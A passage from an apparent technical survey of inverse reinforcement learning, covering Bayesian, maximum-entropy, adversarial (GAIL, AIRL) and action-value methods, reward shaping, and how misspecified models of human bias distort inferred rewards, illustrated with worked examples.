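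The method first trains a neural network to turn images into a short list of features, then freezes the network and samples only the weights on those features. Each demonstration's feature totals stay fixed, so testing new weights takes only a few multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop and trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score. However, the method requires ranked demonstrations, and its posterior doesn't capture uncertainty about the frozen features.

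Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep ordinary demonstrations but reverse the calculation. Going from rewards to optimal action values means solving the task, while the opposite direction takes a single step:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q\*(s′, b)]

Without discounting, if the best plan from the current state is worth −5 and the best plan from the next state is worth −4.5, this step's reward must be −0.5. The ValueWalk sampler therefore proposes action values, computes the rewards they imply, and evaluates the prior on those rewards. On a grid of 144 cells, it needed 0.77 seconds for each effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk.

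ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours on small control tasks such as balancing a pole, while an approximate method called AVRIL took one to five minutes. AVRIL fits a bell curve to each reward instead of sampling, but it ties the rewards to one estimate of the action values, which makes the curves too narrow. The 2026 method, QVIRL, fits a joint distribution over the action values themselves. On the 100 random grids, Bajgar and colleagues tested intervals that should contain the true reward 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 90% of the time for QVIRL, 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL.

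QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a leading method that returns no posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for games of this size, so the evidence that QVIRL's intervals are accurate comes from the grids. QVIRL's distribution is trained only on the states in its data, so the researchers recommend adding states that the demonstrator didn't visit.

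### When the true reward is not among the candidates

A posterior only compares the candidate rewards with one another, so it can strongly favor a wrong one when the true reward is not among them. Suppose the person's true penalty for crossing the lawn is 2, but the learner considers only penalties of 4 and 0. The path and the lawn route then have equal total penalties of 5, and the person takes each half the time. With β = 1, every path choice multiplies the odds for a penalty of 4 by 7.4, and every crossing divides them by 7.4. If either route leads by two choices, one of the candidates has a posterior probability of 0.98. A wrong candidate has a probability of at least 98% in 92% of cases after 100 choices and in about 97% after 1,000, with chance determining which one.

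The performance bound fails too. A learner that assigns almost all its probability to a penalty of 4 for crossing the lawn goes round even when crossing would save seven minutes, and so loses 1.5 under the true reward. Its 95th-percentile regret is still zero, because going round is the best choice under the reward it considers almost certain.

Allowing any cost between 0 and 10 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if the person avoided only wet grass and the learner had no measure of wetness. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule assumes the robot and the demonstrator share the same features.

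Comparing the predictions with the behaviour would expose the mistake about the lawn, because both candidates predict a split of about 88 to 12 in one direction or the other, while the person's choices split evenly. Inferring β along with the reward, as Bobu and colleagues did with their robot arm, would push β towards zero and remove the false confidence. Neither method would catch a wrong reward that predicts the recorded behaviour well, such as the one that penalises driving fast with the wipers on.

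## Learning rewards with neural networks

To compute the expected features in the maximum-entropy gradient, the learner has to go through every state. Barnes and colleagues did this for a road network with 200 million states, but it is infeasible for a robot arm. An arm with seven joints has 10¹⁴ states even if the angle and speed of each joint are each divided into only ten levels. The computation also requires a model of how actions change the state, and often nobody has a good model of what happens when the hand touches something.

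Linear rewards are also limiting because they can only add up features that someone has already chosen. A neural network can combine raw measurements in ways nobody specified, for instance by penalising speed only when the road is wet.

### A network in place of the weights

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network g(φ(s), θ), where θ now stands for the network's parameters. The maximum-entropy gradient then splits into two factors, summed over states:

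(N_D − N_θ) · ∂g/∂θ

N_D is how often the demonstrators visited a state, and N_θ is how often the current reward predicts they would. Each update has four steps:

1. The network assigns a reward to every state.
2. Soft value iteration finds the policy for those rewards.
3. A forward pass computes the expected visits under that policy.
4. The difference in visits goes back through the network as an error signal.

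If the three routes across the park are the states and all start with equal rewards, the signals are +0.37 for the path, −0.13 for the lawn and −0.23 for the long way. The update raises the path's reward, and usually also the rewards of states that the network represents similarly. A single-layer network is equivalent to Ziebart and colleagues' linear method. With wider filters, a state's reward can also depend on its surroundings, so nobody has to hand-code features such as distance to the nearest wall.

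Wulfmeier and colleagues' method did about as well as the best earlier methods on an existing benchmark and better on a new one whose reward had more complicated interactions. Both benchmarks were small grid tasks, which they call strongly simplified, and the demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30% random actions mixed in.

A planner can reuse the resulting reward. But steps 2 and 3 still need known dynamics and cover every state at every update, so the method removes the limit on features but not on the size of the state space. It also no longer guarantees that the search won't get stuck at a local maximum.

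### Estimating the sum from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, dealt with size by estimating the troublesome sum from a sample of paths. They write the method in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, it maximises

average of r(x) over demonstrations − log [ (1/M) Σ exp(r(xⱼ)) / q(xⱼ) ]

where r(x) is the total reward of path x, and x₁ to x_M are sampled paths. Dividing by q(xⱼ), the probability of sampling that path, stops frequently sampled paths from counting too much. This is called importance sampling.

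The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sampler. With the weights fitted earlier, the exponentiated rewards of the three park routes add up to 0.0111. A sampler that draws the routes 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, matching the walkers, gives exactly this sum from any single path. If the sampler instead draws the long way 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, twenty samples have a two in three chance of containing only the long way, and the estimate is then about a tenth of the true value.

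The best sampler therefore favours paths with high reward, but the reward is what the learner is trying to find. Finn and colleagues' solution is to improve both together:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add its paths to a pool.
2. Adjust the reward network, raising the reward of the demonstrations and lowering that of the pooled paths according to their importance weights.
3. Improve the controller slightly for the new reward, without letting it move too far from the old one.

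This approach needs no model of the dynamics in advance, because the robot's own movements provide the data, and it avoids solving the whole task for every new reward. The researchers had to add demonstrations to each small batch of sampled paths, because otherwise the objective often grew without limit. They also penalised abrupt changes in reward along a path and rewarded steady progress during a demonstration. The reward for steady progress suits putting a plate in a rack, but not a task that goes back and forth.

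The researchers tested the method on a real two-armed robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in which a person moved the arm by hand. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate in a dish rack. A cost function they wrote themselves had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The learned controller succeeded every time, as did new controllers trained for other slots using the learned reward. An earlier method that didn't adapt its sampler never succeeded.

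In the second task, the robot poured almonds into a cup that it had to locate by camera. The controller succeeded 84.7% of the time when the researchers kept adjusting the reward while training for a new cup position, but only 34% of the time when they learned the reward once and reused it. Finn and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations covered too little of the variation in the task, so the reward was accurate only near the paths it was trained on. They point out that one can still keep the policy and discard the reward. That's fine if the robot only has to pour almonds, but it gives up the reusable definition of the task that made IRL attractive.

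### Learning a policy directly

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants the behaviour should learn a reward at all. Their argument uses the occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" proves that fitting an unrestricted reward by maximum causal entropy, and then finding the best policy for it, gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. On this view, the reward is only a set of Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match. Older algorithms such as Abbeel and Ng's match feature totals, which are a coarser summary of behavior.

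An exact match would be useless with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise mismatches smoothly. Their method, known as GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. Here the policy produces behaviour, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator. With D defined this way (many papers reverse the labels), the objective is

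min_π max_D E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H is the causal entropy and λ its weight. As the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the training, the learner runs its policy, takes a gradient step to improve the discriminator, and then takes a limited step to make the policy harder to detect. One small policy step replaces the full reinforcement learning problem that older methods solve for every reward.

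Alternating like this can be unstable. In the worked example of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the weight on speed also kept changing sign, but that algorithm averages its policies, so the overshoots cancel out. GAIL keeps only the latest policy and depends on small steps to prevent oscillation. A discriminator may also rely on irrelevant features. If a person's hand appears in every demonstration image because they were guiding the arm, a network can distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's images by detecting the hand.

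In 2016, GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks. That result is now of historical interest, but later adversarial methods still use GAIL's basic design.

### Why the discriminator ends up with no preference

After training, the discriminator looks like a reward function, since it gives high scores to what the demonstrator does. The mathematics shows otherwise. Let p_E and p_π be the shares of the demonstrator's and the learner's behaviour that a particular state–action pair makes up. That pair contributes

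p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D)

to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E / D = p_π / (1 − D), and therefore

D = p_E / (p_E + p_π)

If the learner matches the demonstrator, p_E = p_π and D is ½ everywhere. In the park, treating each route as one action:

| Route | Walkers | Learner at first | D at first | D once the learner matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
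| Path | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Lawn | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Long way | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

GAIL's policy maximises −log(1 − D), which equals log 2 for every action at the end of training. This constant reward is the trivial solution that Ng and Russell's problem always allowed. If training stops earlier, the discriminator scores some actions higher than others, but these scores reflect how that particular learner differs from the demonstrator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

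### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, keeps the contest but builds the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Since π is already known, training only has to fit f. When D reaches ½, exp(f) must equal π(a | s), which by then matches the demonstrator's policy. So f equals log π_E(a | s), which still ranks the actions. In the park, f ends at −0.36 for the path, −1.61 for the lawn and −2.30 for the long way. The gap between the path and the long way is 1.95, which equals the penalty for four minutes' walking in the maximum-entropy fit.

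The alternating steps are much like GAIL's. The learner runs its policy, trains the discriminator to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, and improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy.

However, f measures how good an action is in the training environment, which combines what the person wants with how that environment works. Suppose the learner subtracts 1 from the reward for walking to the park gate and adds 1 to both ways onward from it. Every route through the gate has the same total as before, so the walkers' behaviour can't reveal the change. If the city then opens a side entrance leading straight to the gate, the learner will overrate it by 1 point, or about two minutes of walking. Changes of this kind are called reward shaping,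 and they have the general form

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for any function Φ of the state. AIRL tries to separate the shaping from the reward by splitting f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward the learner keeps, and h accounts for the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it can't reproduce the trick at the gate. Subtracting 1 at the start would affect every route equally, so adding 1 at the gate would draw people towards it.

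Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and each action's outcome is deterministic. The proof also assumes that training reaches its optimum and that every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. To see why the links matter, suppose a walker on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step, forever. The colours alternate whatever the walker does, so a bonus for white squares doesn't affect the walker's choices and the learner can't detect it. If the walker could later stand still, the bonus could make stopping on a white square attractive. Allowing the walker to stand still during training would remove this problem.

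A reward that depends only on the state can't directly express preferences about actions. If a driver dislikes hard braking itself, g(s) can represent this only if the state records something like recent deceleration. Fu and colleagues also prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that works under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. Allowing action-dependent rewards would therefore lose this guarantee.

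### Testing the reward after a change

Fu and colleagues first tested this on random tasks with 16 states. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. The version whose reward could also depend on actions recovered a shaped reward, and it did only slightly better than random behaviour after the researchers changed the transitions.

They then ran two larger tests. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers moved a wall so that the way round was on the right instead of the left. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forwards after they shrank and disabled two of its legs. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

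| What the learner carried over | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Reward from a discriminator of whole paths, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. It also led the disabled ant to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, although the healthy ant ran sideways and no demonstration had shown crawling. But the ant's score was only 41% of what the true reward achieved, so the learned reward kept the general aim while defining the task less well.

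The comparison with GAIL is a little unfair, because the AIRL rewards were used to train a new policy in the changed environment, while GAIL's policy was not retrained. AIRL's own state–action reward is a better comparison, because it was also used to train a new policy there and still failed. This supports the idea that restricting the reward to states made it transfer.

In both tests, the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, the goal stayed the same, and the true reward was available for scoring. AIRL and GAIL scored about the same when the environment didn't change. On the healthy ant, with 50 demonstrations, the demonstrator scored 1,538, GAIL 1,359, the unrestricted version of AIRL 1,239, and the state-only version 1,089. On a running "cheetah", the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. Restricting the reward can therefore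 reduce performance in the original task, though these are historical benchmark figures from 2017.

Extending the transfer to new start and goal positions has been difficult. Researchers who later studied these changes found that rewards from earlier IRL methods overfitted the demonstrations, even when the task was only to steer a point to the centre of a plane. The maze result doesn't show whether rewards transfer to a new starting position, because that experiment tested a moved wall.

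One response is to learn from several related tasks. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) describes a method that trains on unlabelled demonstrations of many tasks and then infers the reward for a new, similar task from a single demonstration. The paper also reports that the method did well compared with earlier ones when the dynamics changed but the goal stayed the same. The method shifts some of the work to collecting training tasks, which must resemble the new one.

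### Learning action values instead

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, blame much of the instability of adversarial methods on training a reward and a policy against each other. They describe these methods as sensitive to their settings and to minor details of implementation. Their alternative is to train a single function, the soft action value Q. The equations of soft value iteration then give the state values V and the policy, and rearranging the first of them gives the reward:

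r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

The learner chooses Q to maximise

E_demonstrator[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

where s₀ is a starting state and the first average gives later steps less weight. The first term raises the reward of what the demonstrator did. The second prevents the learner from raising the value of everything at once. The function φ controls the size of the rewards. For example, φ(x) = x − αx² penalises large ones. In a task with a single choice and φ(x) = x, the objective is the average log probability of the demonstrations, exactly what Ziebart and colleagues maximised.

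When there are only a few possible actions, the learner doesn't need to alternate between updating a reward and updating a policy. It computes the value function V and the reward r from Q, then takes a gradient step. If Q can be any function, the objective has no local optima besides the global one, but this no longer holds when Q is a neural network. With continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the learner can't compute V exactly because that requires integrating over all actions. Garg and colleagues then train a separate policy to approximate V, which brings back some alternation. The method can also learn from recordings alone, whereas GAIL and AIRL have to keep running their policies in the environment.

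In 2021, Garg and colleagues reported state-of-the-art scores on Atari games, three to seven times those of earlier methods, using a third as much interaction with the environment. They also found that the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones and that the method generalised well to unseen goals.

For a given policy, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward, but that reward may not be the right one. Adding 1 to the value of both choices at the park gate leaves the walkers' behaviour unchanged but moves 1 point of reward from the leg before the gate to the legs after it. This is the same shaping problem as before, and the penalty φ, not the walkers' behaviour, determines which reward is learned. A strong correlation with the true reward in the training environment is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward would still be right in a different environment.

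Another way to simplify adversarial training is to train only the discriminator. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) describes one such method, Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting, which replaces exp(f) in AIRL's discriminator with the probabilities of a second policy. When the discriminator is optimal, that policy is the demonstrator's, so no reinforcement learning step is needed. The method predates Roy's thesis, since Garg and colleagues had already compared their own method with it.

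More recent work on avoiding the inner loop comes from Bayesian IRL. Bajgar and colleagues' ValueWalk (2024) and QVIRL (2026) also start from action values and need no adversary. They return a posterior, so they can represent some of the ambiguity that IQ-Learn resolves with a penalty.

### Comparing the methods

All the methods need demonstrations. The table lists what else they need.

| Method | Other inputs | Output | Main cost | Typical failure |
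|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Features; dynamics or a simulator | Mixture of policies | Solving the task every round | Copies the demonstrator's faults |
| Game-theoretic matching | As above, plus the sign of each weight | Mixture of policies | Solving the task every round | A wrong sign |
| Maximum margin planning | Features, maps, a loss | Reward weights | One planning run per example and update | Inconsistent demonstrators |
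| Linear maximum entropy | Features, known dynamics | Reward weights and action probabilities | A pass over all states at every update | Credits a feature correlated with the real one |
| Bayesian IRL | Prior, β, usually known dynamics | Distribution over rewards | Many samples | Confidence in a wrong reward |
| Deep maximum entropy | State measurements, known dynamics | Reward network | A pass over all states at every update | Overfits few demonstrations |
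| Guided cost learning | A system to run | Reward network and policy | Repeated trials | Reward holds only near the sampled paths |
| GAIL | A system to run | Policy | Repeated trials | Unstable training |
| AIRL | A system to run; a state-only true reward, if it is to transfer | Reward network and policy | Repeated trials, then retraining after a change | Shaped reward, unstable training |
| IQ-Learn | Trials are optional | Action values, which give a reward and a policy | Training one network, or two with continuous actions | Shaped reward |

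For the motorway merge, the last four methods need a good simulator, because a learner that improves by running its own policy will cause some bad merges. Any mistakes in how the simulated drivers respond will carry over into the learned reward. IQ-Learn can avoid the simulator by using only recordings, but then it has little evidence about what happens when the car departs from the recorded driving.

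The published results are not a reliable basis for ranking these methods, because researchers tested them on different tasks and often with artificial demonstrators. AIRL learned from a trained policy, and deep maximum entropy learned from an optimal policy with random actions added. Finn and colleagues' robot learned from people, but those people were deliberately showing it a short task.

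## Allowing for demonstrators who make mistakes

A walker takes the 10-minute path round the lawn, although crossing it would take only 6 minutes. The walker may dislike treading on grass, may wrongly think the gate on the far side is locked, or may have been on the phone and missed the turning. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, but a walker who dislikes grass wants routes that avoid it, one who is wrong about the gate would like to know, and one who missed the turning might welcome a reminder.

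The Boltzmann-rational model can represent the walker's dislike of crossing the grass and an occasional slip, but not a false belief about the gate. In the earlier Bayesian example, two path choices raised the probability that the walker minds crossing from 0.5 to 0.98. If the walker doesn't mind grass and is wrong about the gate, the learner's prior was more accurate than its updated estimate.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

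*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is the rule that turns a reward into a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases. The learner is given the person's exact policy π and looks for a planner and a reward that satisfy p(R) = π.

Every reward can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, namely the planner p that ignores its input and always returns π. More data can't help, because the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. The learner also can't hedge, because any policy it follows has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward.

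The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward, and they find several unwelcome pairs that do very well:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
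- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does
- the true planner and the true reward, both with their signs reversed

Each of the first three pairs has a description only slightly longer than that of π. No pair that fits can have a much shorter description than π, because running its planner on its reward produces π. The sign-reversed pair's description is about as long as the true pair's, because it only adds two minus signs.

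Someone with a reversed reward can still be an ordinary person. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which only four tens could beat. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has the tens. Calling is sensible under both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

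Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of each bias and explain why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so picking one pair adds information that isn't in the behaviour. The argument is plausible, but the main conclusion hardly depends on it, because even if the reasonable pair were as simple as possible, it would only tie with the degenerate ones. The proofs do depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

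How much it matters to allow for mistakes depends on what the learned reward is for. A system that maximises a reward of 1 for whatever the person does will copy the person, including every mistake, but that may be all a narrow application needs.

### Doing better than the person

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers a system that observes a user, infers the user's preferences and tries to improve the world accordingly. The "easy" version of this problem is ambitious value learning with unlimited computing power and behavioural data. Christiano sees the remaining difficulty as finding a policy better than the one the system is learning from. A perfect predictor of the walker also predicts the mornings when the walker misses the turning, but predicting them accurately does not identify them as mistakes.

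Separating a person's goals from their mistakes requires an assumption about the person that their behaviour can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals and errors, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator is optimal apart from random noise, which is a strong normative assumption.

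Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, look for weaker assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who plans perfectly for a reward R in every task behaves the same as someone who plans as badly as possible for −R. So they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks. Either assumption rules out the −R explanation, though Shah and colleagues claim only that the resulting methods don't obviously fail.

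### Modelling a known bias

If researchers know which mistakes people tend to make, they can include those mistakes in the demonstrator model. Suppose the learner gives the walker a 20% chance of believing that the gate is locked, in which case they always take the path. With β = 1, the probability that they mind crossing is now only 0.80 after two path choices, and it has fallen to 0.68 after ten. A walker who minds crossing but doesn't hold the false belief would have a 72% chance of crossing at least once in ten choices, so an unbroken run of path choices increasingly suggests the false belief.

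Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences, false beliefs and time inconsistency together. Time inconsistency underlies much procrastination. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal, because one day's delay always reduces a value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it if, for instance, a reward's value is its amount divided by 1 + 0.2 × days of delay. The $110 is then worth more than the $100 a month ahead (15.3 to 14.3), but less when the $100 is available today (91.7 to 100).

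How temptation affects people's behaviour depends on whether they foresee it. Shah and colleagues describe a "naive" planner who sets off for a large reward, passes a smaller one and gives in to it. A "sophisticated" planner expects the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. A learner that assumes rational planning may infer that the naive planner prefers the small reward and that the sophisticated planner dislikes something on the short route.

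In a simple gridworld, the model by Evans and colleagues, like human judges, attributed choices to false beliefs and strong temptations instead of unexplained error. A few actions were often consistent with several sets of preferences. Agreement with the judges shows that the model captures some assumptions people share, but it doesn't show that the model's inferences are correct, because the judges couldn't see the true preferences either.

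Other models limit how far ahead people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models a person as someone who plans a little, acts and then plans again. The method can therefore infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it.

Modelling the wrong bias can be worse than modelling none. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but a learner that attributes every mistake to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A system acting on this could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

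### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner, so that nobody has to specify the bias. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, the naive and sophisticated planners, a short-sighted one, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated this. Each also had a version that chose actions with Boltzmann noise. The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares, and each method received 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies.

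One method was given the rewards for 7,000 of the tasks. It trained the network on those, then froze it and adjusted the rewards in the other 1,000 until the network's output matched the demonstrator. The other method, which was given no rewards, first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks on the assumption that the demonstrator was optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and tried an exact planning algorithm in place of the network.

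They scored each inferred reward by planning with it and measuring the share of the maximum true reward that the plan earned. These are the averages over the six demonstrators of each type:

| Planner used for inference | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
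| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal | 96% | 48% |

Without known rewards, learning the bias barely improved on the better of the two fixed assumptions in either column, but it didn't require knowing in advance which assumption to choose. Known rewards helped most with the noisy naive and sophisticated planners, with a score of about 99%, compared with 77% or less for the fixed assumptions.

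Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. The exact planner also beat the learned planners for biased demonstrators who made no random errors, but it did badly for most of the noisy ones, so the conclusion doesn't hold for all the results.

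One result supports Christiano's point about prediction. When the researchers skipped the initial training on optimal planners, the network predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps 72% of the time, up from 64%. But it became much worse at finding the reward, and acting on the rewards it inferred earned under 3% of the maximum. A test on held-out behaviour would therefore have favoured the wrong reward.

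All the demonstrators were simulated, and each used the same planning rule in every task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Finding out what the person knows

Some extra evidence is easier to get than a full model of human error. Watching Alice in a hand where she has seen Bob's cards would show whether she is trying to win. Telling the walker that the gate is open and seeing which way they go tests the false belief directly.

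Tasks with known rewards serve a similar purpose. If a researcher asks a driver to reach a particular exit as quickly as possible, the driver's errors reveal something about how they plan. The learner can then allow for similar errors when inferring the driver's goal on other trips.

Armstrong and Mindermann would regard this evidence as useful but dependent on assumptions. The walker test assumes that the walker believed what they were told and still wants to arrive. Even seeing the procedure in Alice's head would reveal her motive only if an observer could tell which part of it represented Bob's cards.

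### When mistakes are informative

A biased demonstrator can reveal more about their reward than a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four equally likely rewards that put different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. One who planned three steps ahead merged when the weight on speed was low, but left the road to overtake when it was high.

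Chan and colleagues used the log loss to measure how much probability the learner gave to the true reward. The learner found out almost nothing from the far-sighted driver, and the probability stayed at about 25%. It rose to about 50% with the short-sighted driver, because that driver's behaviour separated the high weights from the low ones. In small random tasks, every bias they tried improved the inference at some strength, except a model of loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity to gains.

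In all of these results, the learner had a correct model of the demonstrator's bias. A learner that wrongly modeled the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational could end up further from the truth than its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator headed for a small reward nearby because the large one was beyond its planning horizon. The learner inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

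However, the model of the demonstrator didn't have to be perfect. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly. That might help with a robot arm, but it would be dangerous on a real motorway, where the informative behaviour would be driving off the road.

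They used simulations partly because a real person's true reward is unknown. Asking people doesn't fully solve this, since their answers may contain the same biases as their actions.

### How error in the model becomes error in the reward

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference in log probability between what the person does and what the model predicts.

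The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any recorded data and any model, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model as little as you like but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs a demonstrator who is biased towards the exact actions recorded but not towards almost identical ones. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice.

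The encouraging result rules out such people. It assumes that the log probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward weights θ, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The inequality bounds the squared distance, so halving the divergence reduces the guaranteed distance by only about 30%. The assumption can fail even in a simple navigation task. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward, which sets aside the ambiguity that affects most IRL problems.

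They derive bounds for a person who discounts differently from the model or misunderstands how actions change the state. For a wrong discount factor, with A actions and rewards of at most R_max, the divergence is at most

2A · R_max · |γ_model − γ_person| / ((1 − γ_model)(1 − γ_person))

With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound comes to about 9. A model that chose actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6 from any person, so the bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. It still shows that the error has to shrink as the two discount factors approach each other.

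The experiments were more reassuring than the bound. In gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a network to copy these players and used it as the demonstrator. As they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this copy, the inferred reward steadily improved.

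This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the model of people was improved by mixing in more and more of the correct answer, which researchers don't have in practice.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors are harmless. They suppose the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that fits its assumed model perfectly, while the person actually follows a different rule. An error is harmless by one standard if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

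| Assumed model | Errors tolerated for the same optimal policies | Errors tolerated for the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | Fails even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

Suppose a driver takes the best of three gaps in traffic 60% of the time, the worst 30% and the middle one 10%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will still identify the best gap, but it will rank the other two the wrong way round, so if a lorry fills the best gap, it will prefer the worst one. The learner can therefore identify the best option despite many kinds of occasional mistake, but it will get even that wrong if the demonstrator usually makes the wrong choice, as a procrastinator does.

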